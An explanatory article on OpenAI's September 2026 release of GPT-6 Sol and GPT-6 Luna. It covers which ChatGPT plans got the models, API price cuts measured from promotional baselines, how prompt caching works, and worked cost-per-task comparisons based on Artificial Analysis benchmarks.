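# OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna: the September 2026 release, its prices and its performance claims

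## What OpenAI released on 22 September 2026

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce text and computer code. OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released them on 22 September 2026. Both rank below GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, released nineteen days earlier, and both cost half or less of what OpenAI was then charging for their predecessors. OpenAI explained in its launch post, *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, that it added them because "work happens at different scales, rhythms, and budgets", though the most demanding projects still call for Astra. OpenAI's rival Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the same day, and OpenAI released an upgraded GPT-6.1 Sol a week later.

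### API, token, agent, reasoning effort

Most of the announcement concerns the API (application programming interface), which lets a developer's software send requests to OpenAI's computers and receive the model's answers without a chat window. OpenAI charges by usage, so a company that sends ten times as many requests of the same kind pays about ten times as much.

OpenAI charges by the token, a word or part of a word that models read and write as a unit. In English, a token averages roughly three-quarters of a word. OpenAI quotes prices per million tokens and charges more for output (what the model writes) than for input (what it reads).

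An agent is a model that works through a job in many steps using tools, such as a web browser, a folder of files or a program that runs code. Each step is a new paid request, which usually includes the history of the job so far. In *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, written for the technology site VentureBeat, Franzen (2026) therefore links the cost of running agents to the number of model calls in a workflow and the amount of earlier material sent again with each call. According to OpenAI figures reported by Pogorelec (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices*, the company's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of tokens a day at API prices, and researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000 worth.

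Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model thinks, by generating intermediate tokens, before it answers. Higher effort usually improves the answers, but it also usually raises the bill because developers pay for these tokens as output. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists six settings for that model: none, low, medium (the default), high, xhigh and max. A test score for GPT-6 Sol therefore means little without the effort setting used. OpenAI ran Sol at xhigh for some of its published comparisons and at max for others.

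### From GPT-5.6 to GPT-6

The names Sol and Luna date from 26 June 2026, when OpenAI began a limited preview of the GPT-5.6 generation. The announcement, *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), introduced three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a balanced model for everyday work; and Luna, a fast and affordable one. It also introduced the naming system OpenAI has used since, in which the number identifies a model's generation and the name identifies its tier, which continues across generations. OpenAI said that tiers "can advance on their own cadence", so it can release a new model in one tier without updating the others.

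At the US government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, though it objected to making such a process the long-term default. General release followed on 9 July, with Sol still the flagship, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026). API requests that specified only "gpt-5.6" went to Sol.

OpenAI gave that top place to GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, adding a fourth name above the three in its June scheme. The company called Astra "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world" ("aligned" means, roughly, that it behaves as its developers and users intend). Franzen recalls that OpenAI's president also declared the start of the "AGI era", the age of artificial general intelligence.

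The Sol tier kept its name when Astra arrived, but it dropped from first to second in OpenAI's range. Franzen describes GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as "mid-priced and lower tier models". Any comparison between GPT-6 Sol and its predecessor is therefore with a former flagship, because GPT-5.6 Sol had been the best model OpenAI sold until that same month.

OpenAI did not release a GPT-6 Terra alongside Sol and Luna. GPT-5.6 Terra stayed available, and the tier had no GPT-6 model until GPT-6.1 Terra, whose rollout is listed under 26 October in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. For about a month, the GPT-6 range covered only the top two tiers and the bottom one, and the older model filled the gap between Sol and Luna.

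### What OpenAI disclosed about the two models

OpenAI said it had trained Sol and Luna "with similar methods as GPT‑6 Astra", and that this brought the advances behind Astra to faster and cheaper models. It listed advances in professional work, factuality, coding, alignment and computer use, which means operating software through its ordinary screens and menus. "Similar methods" could include training a smaller model from scratch by the same recipe, or training it on a larger model's outputs, a technique known as distillation. OpenAI did not specify which it had used, if either.

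OpenAI also did not disclose how many parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) either model has. That number largely determines how much computation each token takes. OpenAI attributed the price cut to improvements in caching (storing text the model has already processed, for reuse) and inference (running a finished model). Without the parameter counts, nobody outside the company can work out how much of the cut comes from these improvements, how much from smaller models and how much from a lower profit margin.

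Franzen reports that OpenAI intends Sol for complex, recurring work by programmers and office workers, such as building features, reviewing code, debugging and analysing data. Luna is intended for high volumes of narrower tasks, such as summarising, extracting information and answering straightforward questions.

Sol and Luna very probably have a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, judging by the models they succeed and the model above them. The context window is the amount of text a model can handle at once, including both the request and the answer. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists 1,050,000 tokens for all three GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* gives the same total for Astra, with at most 922,000 tokens of input (about 700,000 English words) and 128,000 of output.

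Luna accepts text and images and answers in text. OpenAI's *Release notes* describe this in a 10 November entry on processing requests within India, Japan and Australia. Luna can read the amounts from a photographed invoice, for example, but can't generate images. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra have the same input and output types, so GPT-6 Sol probably does too.

OpenAI also said it had given both models Astra's communication style. Pogorelec lists the differences as slightly shorter answers, less jargon, fewer low-value details and fewer unusual turns of phrase, with the substance intact. The models are also supposed to be more precise in technical and coding conversations. Developers pay for every token of an answer, so shorter answers save them a little money.

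### Who could use them on the first day

Developers could call both models through the API from 22 September, under the names `gpt-6-sol` and `gpt-6-luna`. Availability in ChatGPT was more complicated, because ChatGPT had by then become three products. Chat is the familiar conversation window. ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI launched with GPT-5.6 in July, is an agent that carries out multi-step tasks, can run on a schedule, and can use files and applications on the user's computer. Codex is OpenAI's programming agent. All three are in the ChatGPT desktop app on every plan, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, rolls out GPT-5.6 model family*, published at the time of the July launch.

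OpenAI made the new models available in Work and Codex. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026) reports that both models went to the paid individual plans, Plus and Pro, and to the organisational plans, Business, Enterprise and Edu. People on the Free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription, received only Luna, and only in the desktop app. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT's new GPT-6 Sol and Luna models are faster*, warned that eligible users might have to wait because OpenAI was releasing the models gradually. Pogorelec explains that OpenAI did this to keep the service stable.

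GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna were not available in ChatGPT's ordinary Chat mode, as Pogorelec and TechRadar's *GPT-6 just exposed something confusing about ChatGPT* both reported the day after the launch. Some subscribers could use Astra in Chat, although TechRadar's article says it was excluded too. A help page from early September, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, describes a "GPT-6 Pro" option, powered by Astra, that OpenAI was rolling out in ChatGPT for Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. Notebookcheck found that Plus subscribers had Astra only in Work and Codex and needed a Pro plan to use it in Chat.

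The table combines these sources to show which GPT-6 models OpenAI had assigned to each plan by the end of 22 September, ignoring delays in the rollout.

| Plan | GPT-6 models in Chat | GPT-6 models in Work and Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free, Go | none | Luna, in the desktop app |
| Plus | none | Astra, Sol, Luna |
| Pro, Business | Astra, as GPT-6 Pro | Astra, Sol, Luna |
| Enterprise | Astra, as GPT-6 Pro, if the organisation allowed it | Sol and Luna; Astra if the organisation allowed it |
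| Edu | none listed | Sol and Luna; Astra if the organisation allowed it |

On 22 September, Plus subscribers who opened the usual chat window still got GPT-5.6 Sol, in a version that OpenAI had tuned for everyday conversation in August. Free and Go users got GPT-5.6 Luna, which became their default at about the same time, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*.

Moon (2026), in *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT*, reported the start of the rollout to Chat on 8 October, about two weeks later. The headline was overstated, or at least premature, because OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* still assigned GPT-5.6 Luna to Free and Go users as late as December. On the paid plans, GPT-6 Sol took over the thinking levels from Instant to Extra High. The menu calls it just "GPT-6", so many people have presumably used Sol without seeing its full name.

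OpenAI had shipped Astra switched off in Enterprise and Edu workspaces, so a workspace owner had to enable it, either for everyone or for particular roles. This applied even to workspaces that had opted in to early access to new models, and access would not turn on automatically after two weeks. GPT-6.1 Sol, released on 29 September, also required an administrator to enable it.

Less is documented about GPT-6 Sol and Luna. OpenAI's release notes for Enterprise and Edu have no entry for 22 September. The 7 October entry, on GPT-6 in Chat, mentions an "existing GPT-6 Sol access setting" and adds that administrators can turn access off. Administrators so had this setting by early October at the latest, but the notes do not record whether it was on or off by default. If the setting was off, an organisation's employees could not use Sol, even if their plan included it.

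### OpenAI's three main statements

OpenAI made many individual comparisons in its launch post. As *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* relays them, they come under three main statements:

1. API prices for both models are 50% lower than the promotional prices of their GPT-5.6 predecessors.
2. The models perform better than those predecessors, and on several tests of professional work, coding and computer use GPT-6 Sol matches or beats dearer Claude models from Anthropic at a much lower cost per task.
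3. GPT-6 Sol makes about half as many mistakes as GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal OpenAI test, which draws on real conversations in which users had flagged an error.

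## Price per token: how large the cut was

GPT-6 Sol costs exactly half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol cost on the day of the release. GPT-6 Luna's input price is also half its predecessor's, and Franzen calculates that its output price is 58.3% lower. The table gives standard prices in dollars per million tokens, from the price lists OpenAI published in August for the GPT-5.6 models and in late September for the GPT-6 models. Cached input is text that OpenAI reuses from an earlier request.

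| Model | Input | Output | Cached input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.40 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.02 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 | $1.00 |

OpenAI charges five times as much per output token as per input token for all three GPT-6 models. For GPT-5.6 Luna it charged six times as much, so Luna's output price fell by a larger percentage than its input price. Because the GPT-6 models share the same ratio, Astra costs five times as much as Sol for the same tokens, and Sol costs twenty times as much as Luna, whatever the mix of input and output.

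### The promotional baseline

OpenAI measured its 50% cut from promotional prices that were already well below the GPT-5.6 models' launch prices, so the cut from launch prices was larger than 50%. The next table shows how each tier's input and output prices changed over the summer.

| From | Luna | Terra | Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 June | $1 / $6 | $2.50 / $15 | $5 / $30 |
| 30 July | $0.20 / $1.20 | $2 / $12 | $5 / $30 |
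| 21 August | $0.20 / $1.20 | $2 / $12 | $4 / $20 |
| 22 September | $0.10 / $0.50 (GPT-6) | $2 / $12 (still GPT-5.6) | $2 / $10 (GPT-6) |

OpenAI announced the June prices with the preview of GPT-5.6. It made the first cuts three weeks after general release, lowering Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20% but leaving Sol's unchanged, according to its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). On 21 August, it lowered Sol's input price by 20% and its output price by 33%, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. Reuters' *OpenAI Cuts Developer Pricing For Frontier GPT-5.6 Sol Model* (2026) described that cut as lasting three months. Cached input prices also fell each time. *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a price comparison on OpenAI's developer forum, lists drops from 50 to 40 cents for Sol and from 10 to 2 cents for Luna.

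GPT-6 Sol costs 60% less for input and 67% less for output than GPT-5.6 Sol did at launch. GPT-6 Luna costs 90% less for input and 92% less for output than GPT-5.6 Luna did at launch, but most of that drop came in July. A company that processed a billion input tokens a month with Luna would have paid $1,000 a month at the June price, $200 at the July price and $100 at the September price.

The word "promotional" strictly fits only Sol. OpenAI presented the July cuts to Luna and Terra as savings it was passing on to customers, and gave them no end date. On Sol's documentation page, OpenAI offered the August price "at least through November 21, 2026", and later moved the date to 30 November. The 50% figure for Sol therefore compares a temporary price with a lasting one. A spokesperson told Franzen that the GPT-6 Sol and Luna prices are permanent, and neither promotional nor introductory. "Permanent"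 presumably means only that the prices have no expiry date, since OpenAI had just changed the price of every GPT-5.6 model within two months of releasing it.

A developer deciding on 22 September whether to switch was paying the promotional price, so that was the right baseline. Measured against it, OpenAI stated Sol's price cut exactly and slightly understated Luna's.

After the cut, GPT-6 Sol cost the same as GPT-5.6 Terra on input and 17% less on output, although Terra is the lower tier. Developers who had chosen Terra to save money could now switch to a newer, higher-tier model and pay less for output.

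Although the price of a Sol token fell by more than half over the summer, prices rose for customers who always buy OpenAI's best model. In June that model was GPT-5.6 Sol, at $5 for input and $30 for output. From 3 September it was Astra, at $10 and $50, which is twice as much for input and two-thirds more for output.

### How prompt caching works

Few developers who run agents pay the full input price for most of their input tokens. Agents resend their history at every step, so nearly all of each request repeats the previous one. With prompt caching, OpenAI doesn't have to process the repeated tokens again, and it charges a tenth of the input price for them.

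When a model processes a token, it calculates intermediate results called key-value states, which it uses to process later tokens. These calculations are most of the work of reading a long prompt. OpenAI explains in its prompt caching guide that the cache stores these states, not the text itself. If the next request begins with the same text, the model loads the stored states and processes only the tokens that follow. It still generates a new answer, so caching lowers only the price of input.

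Suppose an agent on GPT-6 Sol starts a job with 20,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and code. OpenAI processes them and writes the states to the cache. The agent's second request contains the same 20,000 tokens followed by 2,000 new ones, perhaps the result of a test. OpenAI finds the stored states, charges the cached price for the 20,000 tokens and processes only the remaining 2,000. The third request can reuse all 22,000.

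A request reuses stored states (a cache hit) only if it meets several conditions:

- The opening of the prompt must match the stored opening exactly, from the first token to a breakpoint, which is a marked position where a stored stretch ends.
- The matching stretch must be at least 1,024 tokens long.
- The stored states must not have expired. OpenAI keeps them for at least 30 minutes.
- The request must come from the same organisation and reach a machine that holds the states.

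Because matching is exact, the order of a prompt matters. A developer who puts the current time in the first line changes the start of every request and never gets a cache hit, while putting it in the last line keeps everything above it reusable. Tool descriptions come near the start of a prompt, before the developer's instructions and the conversation, so adding or reordering tools can break the match for everything that follows. OpenAI's *Prompt cache diagnostics* lists other common causes of a miss, including a change of model, output format or processing speed.

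Since GPT-5.6, OpenAI has charged 1.25 times the input price for tokens it writes to the cache. That is $2.50 per million tokens on GPT-6 Sol and 12.5 cents on GPT-6 Luna. This rate replaces the ordinary input price for those tokens. In the example, input for the agent's first two requests costs 5.9 cents with caching and would cost 8.4 cents without it.

Writing text to the cache costs 25% more than ordinary input, and each later read costs 90% less. Caching therefore saves money if a developer reuses at least 28% of the written tokens once. OpenAI calculates that sending the same text ten times costs 2.15 times its ordinary input price with caching, compared with 10 times without it.

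The 1,024-token minimum matters most for Luna, because the narrow tasks OpenAI recommends it for often need only short instructions. A developer pays full price for instructions below the minimum, however often they are repeated, so making them longer can save money. Sending instructions of *L* tokens in *N* requests costs as much as *N* × *L* ordinary tokens. Extending them to 1,024 tokens and caching them costs as much as 1,024 × (1.25 + 0.1 × (*N* − 1)) ordinary tokens. For ten requests, this is cheaper if the original instructions have at least 221 tokens. The added text can be something useful, such as worked examples of the task.

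### What OpenAI changed to raise hit rates

OpenAI promised higher cache hit rates by default with the GPT-6 models. Pogorelec lists related features: monitoring and diagnostic tools, breakpoints that developers can place, and a cache that stays valid after changes to reasoning effort or to the tools an agent may use.

Most of this was in place before 22 September. The 90% discount predates GPT-5.6, and developers had been able to place their own breakpoints since that generation. OpenAI dates the monitoring dashboard to 20 August and the diagnostic tool to 8 September. With Astra, on 3 September, developers gained the ability to change reasoning effort during a conversation without losing the cache. On older models, changing the effort could alter hidden instructions at the start of the prompt, so nothing after them matched the cache. GPT-6 models accept the new setting as an item at the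 end of the conversation, so the start of the prompt stays the same. Developers can also preserve the cache by keeping the full list of tools in the prompt and specifying separately which ones the model may use.

OpenAI's evidence for the higher hit rates comes from GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* relays GitHub's report that the changes reduced the share of prompt tokens needing fresh processing by more than 50% across billions of requests. Although the sample is large, it comes from a single customer with an unusually repetitive workload. The reduction is also relative, so a customer that had been processing 20% of its tokens afresh would gain more than 10 percentage points, while one that had been processing 4% could gain at most 4.

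In a forum post, *Gpt-5.6 prompt caching fails on partial prefixes*, a developer reported that GPT-5.6 requests missed the cache when they shared a long opening but ended with different questions. The developer tried openings of about 3,900 to 45,000 tokens and waited between three seconds and fifteen minutes before repeating them.

The likely cause is a change in where OpenAI places breakpoints automatically. On GPT-5.5 it placed them every 2,048 tokens, so a shared manual or set of instructions would match up to the last breakpoint before the text diverged. From GPT-5.6 on, it places one at the end of the latest message. If that message is the user's question, the question is stored with the shared text, and a request with a different question doesn't match. The developer then pays the higher write price every time. OpenAI still warns of this problem on "GPT-5.6 or later" and advises developers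 to place their own breakpoint after the shared text, so the better defaults don't help everyone automatically.

### One bill worked out

An agent that makes 40 requests in a job, each with an average of 50,000 input tokens and a reply of 1,250 tokens, uses 2 million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens. If 90% of the input comes from the cache, OpenAI charges the full input price for 200,000 tokens and the cached price for 1.8 million. The last column shows the total if OpenAI also writes all 200,000 uncached tokens to the cache.

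| Model | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | Total | Total with cache writes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.040 | $0.036 | $0.060 | $0.136 | $0.146 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.020 | $0.018 | $0.025 | $0.063 | $0.068 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.80 | $0.72 | $1.00 | $2.52 | $2.72 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $0.40 | $0.36 | $0.50 | $1.26 | $1.36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $2.00 | $1.80 | $2.50 | $6.30 | $6.80 |

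The totals with cache writes are closer to what an agent would cost, because each step normally stores its new material for the next one. Cache writes add about 8% to the GPT-6 bills. The Sol bill halves between generations with or without them, provided both models use the same number of tokens. At GPT-5.6 Sol's launch prices, the job would have cost $3.40 before cache writes.

Output makes up 2.4% of the tokens in this job but 40% of the GPT-6 Sol bill. The developer pays $1.26 for 2.05 million tokens, an average of about 61 cents per million, which is far below the $2 on the price list.

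That average depends heavily on the hit rate. If *h* is the share of input that comes from the cache, the GPT-6 Sol bill before cache writes is $4.50 − $3.60 × *h*. The bill is $4.50 with no caching, $1.62 at a hit rate of 80% and $1.26 at 90%, so a drop from 90% to 80% raises it by 29%. If the hit rate dropped to 55%, the job would cost $2.52, the same as on GPT-5.6 Sol at 90%, and the developer would save nothing from the price cut.

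A hit rate of 90% is realistic for an agent but high for other work. OpenAI cites one agent with long shared instructions that exceeded 90% and a system for grading chatbot conversations that reached about 70%. The grading system reads a new conversation in every request, so it has less to reuse. At 70%, the same number of tokens would cost $1.98 on GPT-6 Sol.

Better caching can also make the saving larger than 50%. The job would cost $3.24 on GPT-5.6 Sol with an 80% cache hit rate. Moving it to GPT-6 Sol and halving the share of fresh tokens, roughly as GitHub did, would reduce the cost by 61%, to $1.26.

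### Long prompts, slow service and fast service

When a request contains more than 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles the input and cached input prices and raises the output price by half. OpenAI states on Astra's documentation page that these higher prices apply to the full request, and it lists the same multiples for Sol and Luna. On GPT-6 Sol, an uncached prompt of 272,000 tokens costs 54 cents, while one of 280,000 tokens costs $1.12.

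Once an agent's history grows past the threshold, that history costs double at every later step, even when it comes from the cache. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the older part of a conversation with a shorter version. Changing the text causes a cache miss, but the shorter prompt can still be cheaper overall.

OpenAI charges half the standard prices for Batch, which processes large sets of requests when OpenAI has time, and Flex, which handles individual requests that don't need fast answers. With either service, the bill in the worked example would be 63 cents on GPT-6 Sol, before cache writes. GPT-5.6 had the same discount, so developers using Batch were already paying $2 and $10 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the standard price of GPT-6 Sol. Their prices fell 50% in September, to $1 and $5, the same percentage cut as for standard prices.

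Fast mode, which OpenAI formerly called Priority processing, costs twice the standard price. OpenAI advertised that it made GPT-5.6 Sol up to 2.5 times faster with no change in intelligence. GPT-6 Sol in Fast mode costs $4 for input and $20 for output, so a developer could switch to Fast mode and pay the same as before the price cut. Customers who need OpenAI to process their data within a particular region pay another 10%.

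OpenAI charges separately for some of the tools its models use, and those prices did not fall when token prices did. A web search costs one cent on any model, plus the tokens the model reads in the results. One cent buys 5,000 input tokens on GPT-6 Sol and 100,000 on GPT-6 Luna. On Luna, seven searches would cost more than all 2.05 million tokens in the worked bill.

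## Cost per task: what the work costs once token use is counted

A developer's bill depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens used, which can differ widely between models doing the same work. Cost per task reflects both. It is the average bill for one job, counting everything the model reads and writes.

For a single task, the bill is a sum over the types of token:

cost = (fresh input × its price) + (cache writes × their price) + (cached input × its price) + (output × its price)

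A task on GPT-6 Sol costs (2*F* + 2.5*W* + 0.2*H* + 10*O*) ÷ 1,000,000 dollars, where *F* is the number of fresh input tokens, *W* the number written to the cache, *H* the number read from the cache and *O* the number of output tokens. Output includes the tokens a model generates while thinking.

When GPT-5.5 came out, the research firm SemiAnalysis argued that cost per task, rather than cost per token, is the "true north star metric" for model pricing. To see why, suppose two agents start with 10,000 tokens of instructions, and each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, 500 of them written by the model. Agent A's tokens are billed at GPT-6 Sol's prices, and it finishes in 10 steps. Agent B's tokens cost half as much, but it needs 20 steps.

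| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input / output price per million | $2 / $10 | $1 / $5 |
| Steps | 10 | 20 |
| Total input tokens | 190,000 | 580,000 |
| Total output tokens | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Bill without caching | $0.43 | $0.63 |
| Bill with caching | $0.152 | $0.163 |

The agent that takes twice as many steps uses three times as much input, because it resends a growing history with each step. Caching removes most of the added cost, but even with half-price tokens, this agent still costs 7% more.

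The gaps between real models are larger. Anthropic charges $4 for input and $20 for output on Claude Opus 5.5, 60% less than OpenAI charges for GPT-6 Astra. But at maximum effort, Opus 5.5 cost $5.98 per task in *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, a results page from Artificial Analysis, an evaluation firm that runs the same tests on hundreds of models. Astra cost $3.26 per task on the same tests.

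### How Artificial Analysis measures it

Artificial Analysis combines its tests into a score called the Intelligence Index. The version in use in late September 2026 had ten tests, which included long office projects, programming, physics problems and factual questions. For each test, the firm adds up the charges for all types of token and divides by the number of tasks. It then averages the results with the weights it uses for the score:

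cost per task = Σ (weight of the test × total bill for the test ÷ number of tasks in the test)

The weights matter because the tests differ greatly in size. In the current version, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, single questions answered without tools make up more than three-quarters of the 5,156 tasks but carry only a quarter of the weight. A set of 91 office tasks carries 15%. If those office tasks cost an average of $10 each, they would add $1.50 to the cost per task, however many cheap questions the other tests contained.

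The firm divides total cost by all tasks, including those the model got wrong. If a model costs 50 cents per task and solves half of them, each solved task costs $1. A buyer who can tell good answers from bad would care more about the cost per solved task.

Artificial Analysis does not always test models independently of the companies that make them. Its *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) discloses that it helped OpenAI evaluate the GPT-5.6 models before their release. Its September articles on Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol mention no such arrangement. According to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026), the firm's GPT-6 Sol scores were the only independent measurement published on launch day. The firm may have had early access, or it may have run the tests quickly after the release. Early access wouldn't by itself change the number of tokens a model uses or what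 OpenAI charges for them.

### What the price cut did to the bill

At max effort, GPT-6 Sol cost $1.05 per task and GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.99, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). The cost per task fell by 47%, slightly less than the 50% price cut.

Every Sol price halved, so the same tokens would have cost half of $1.99, or just under $1.00. The remaining 5 or 6 cents must come from token use. The last column of the table isolates token use by dividing each model's cost by its price level. The result is weighted by price, so an output token counts five times as much as a fresh input token and fifty times as much as a cached one.

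| Model at max effort | Input / output price | Cost per task | Price-weighted token use (GPT-5.6 Sol = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 | $1.99 | 100 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $1.05 | 106 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $3.26 | 66 |

GPT-6 Sol's token use was 5% to 6% higher, though chance variation between runs might explain so small a difference. The saving on this test came entirely from lower token prices. GPT-6 Sol scored only one point higher than its predecessor on the index, so developers got about the same result from about the same number of tokens, at half the price.

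The better caching that OpenAI promised with GPT-6 doesn't show up here either, which is not surprising, since most of the caching improvements predate GPT-6 Sol. A higher cache hit rate would have reduced price-weighted use by moving tokens from the full input price to the cached price.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a blended token price, but it doesn't reflect changes in token use because it assumes a fixed mix of seven cached input tokens and two uncached ones for every output token. The blended price is $3.08 per million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol. The same mix gives $1.54 for GPT-6 Sol, exactly half, because every token price halved.

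Astra did become more token-efficient. Its tokens cost 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it cost only 64% more per task because it used about a third fewer price-weighted tokens. One likely reason is that Astra took fewer turns, so the history was billed fewer times. On a test of tasks from 44 occupations, Astra took 24 turns per task at max effort, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 45 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

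OpenAI trained GPT-6 Sol with methods similar to Astra's, but Sol used about 60% more tokens on these tasks, weighted by price. Its tokens cost a fifth as much as Astra's, so each task cost nearly a third as much. A developer who switched from Astra to Sol expecting to save 80% would save 68% on these tasks and get a lower score.

### Why costs from different index versions don't compare

In Artificial Analysis's September tests, GPT-6 Sol cost $1.05 per task, compared with $1.99 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The firm had reported $1.04 per task for GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort in July, but it changed its tests after that, so the July figure can't be compared with the September ones.

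OpenAI's August price cut for Sol hides part of the increase. At July prices, GPT-5.6 Sol would have cost between $2.49 and $2.99 on the September tests, depending on the mix of input and output, so the average task had become 2.4 to 2.9 times as expensive to run.

Astra gives a cleaner comparison because OpenAI didn't change its prices in September. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* records a cost of $1.67 per task at max effort on the version in use at Astra's release. By 9 September, the same model at the same prices cost $3.26 per task, or 95% more.

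Artificial Analysis updated its tests twice between those figures. On 4 September, it dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that had become too easy, and added two much heavier tests (Artificial Analysis, 2026). AA-Briefcase simulates office projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of source files. GDP.pdf contains questions about 100 professional documents totalling 4,592 pages. Three days later, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, the firm replaced a banking test with one of business workflows and moved to a newer version of Terminal-Bench, a programming test. The average cost rose because an office project takes many long requests, while a multiple-choice question takes one short one.

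Comparisons within one version are sound, but they apply only to that version's mix of work. On Artificial Analysis's separate Coding Agent Index, Astra cost $7.09 per task at max effort, about 15% more than GPT-5.6 Sol. On the Intelligence Index, it cost 64% more. The models and prices were the same, but Astra saved many more tokens on programming, where it used a third as many as GPT-5.6 Sol.

On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of the index, which removed three tests, added two and revised three others. GPT-6 Sol's September cost of $1.05 per task therefore can't be compared with any cost measured after that date.

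### Lower effort settings

All the comparisons so far are at max effort, so they are a poor guide to typical costs. A developer who left GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort, its default, would have paid much less per task.

At low effort, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $0.26 per task on the September tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*. That is 87% less than at max. A developer willing to accept the lower score could therefore save more by switching from max to low effort than from the September price cut. Astra's range was narrower, from $0.82 at low to $3.26 at max.

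At low effort, GPT-6 Sol would cost 13 cents per task, half its predecessor's 26 cents, if it used as many tokens. That is only an estimate, because a new model's token use at one effort setting is a poor guide to its use at another. Astra, for example, used a third fewer price-weighted tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort but about a quarter more at low.

More effort also brings diminishing returns. Dubach, a blogger who compared 22 combinations of model and effort on an earlier version of the index, says this starts at high effort for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the same is true of GPT-6 Sol, xhigh and max suit work where a few extra points are worth a much larger bill.

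### Luna

Luna costs very little per task. In July, Artificial Analysis measured GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.21 per task at max effort, using launch prices. The 80% price cut at the end of that month would have cut this to about $0.04. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Luna* put the cost at low effort at $0.01 in early September, before the heavier tests were introduced.

With the same token use, GPT-6 Luna would cost about 2 cents per task at max effort on July's tests. The September tests would raise that. If they increased Luna's cost per task by the same factor as Sol's, it would be 4 to 6 cents, compared with $1.05 for GPT-6 Sol. This is a rough guess, since a small model may give up early on a long project, which would lower the cost, or repeat work without making progress, which would raise it.

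Fronset's *GPT-6 Luna Ties GPT-6 Sol on Financial Scenario Analysis*, from a small benchmark site, measured cost directly on a narrower task. Each run cost $0.0017 with GPT-6 Luna and $0.04 with GPT-6 Sol. Sol was about 24 times as expensive, close to the twentyfold difference in token prices, so the two models must have used similar numbers of tokens. Their scores, 8.63 and 8.8 out of 10, were too close to separate.

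In the same results, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 was also expensive to run despite its cheap tokens. It cost $0.14 per run, more than three times as much as GPT-6 Sol, but Franzen lists its tokens at $1.40 for input and $4.40 for output, well below Sol's prices.

These numbers cover only one kind of financial analysis. Fronset also gives Luna's cost in Batch mode as $0.0015, but OpenAI's 50% discount should have brought it below $0.001. Either the batch runs used more tokens or one of the figures is wrong. An error of that size would not affect the comparison between Luna and Sol, because their costs are much further apart.

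### The cost frontier

OpenAI's four tiers, with up to six effort settings each, give a developer about twenty options. The developer can rule out many of them by plotting score against cost per task and dropping any option that a cheaper one matches or beats. The remaining options form the cost frontier, also called the Pareto frontier.

In July, Artificial Analysis found that no effort setting of GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenAI's mid-range model, was on the cost-performance frontier. For each one, a setting of Sol or Luna scored higher at no extra cost, or as high for less. Sol at reduced effort was a better buy than Terra. On 9 September, the firm found that every setting of Astra, from low to max, was on the frontier.

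GPT-6 Sol at max effort scored 48 points, one more than GPT-5.6 Sol at max, and cost 47% less, so the older model's top setting could no longer be on the frontier after 22 September. Astra at low effort cost $0.82, less than GPT-6 Sol at max, so GPT-6 Sol's top setting was on the frontier only if Astra at low effort scored below 48.

On 29 September, GPT-6.1 Sol scored four points higher than GPT-6 Sol at max effort, for $0.72 per task. GPT-6 Sol's max setting lost any place it had on the frontier, as did any of its other settings that cost more than $0.72 and scored no higher than max. According to Artificial Analysis, every setting of GPT-6.1 Sol was on the new frontier.

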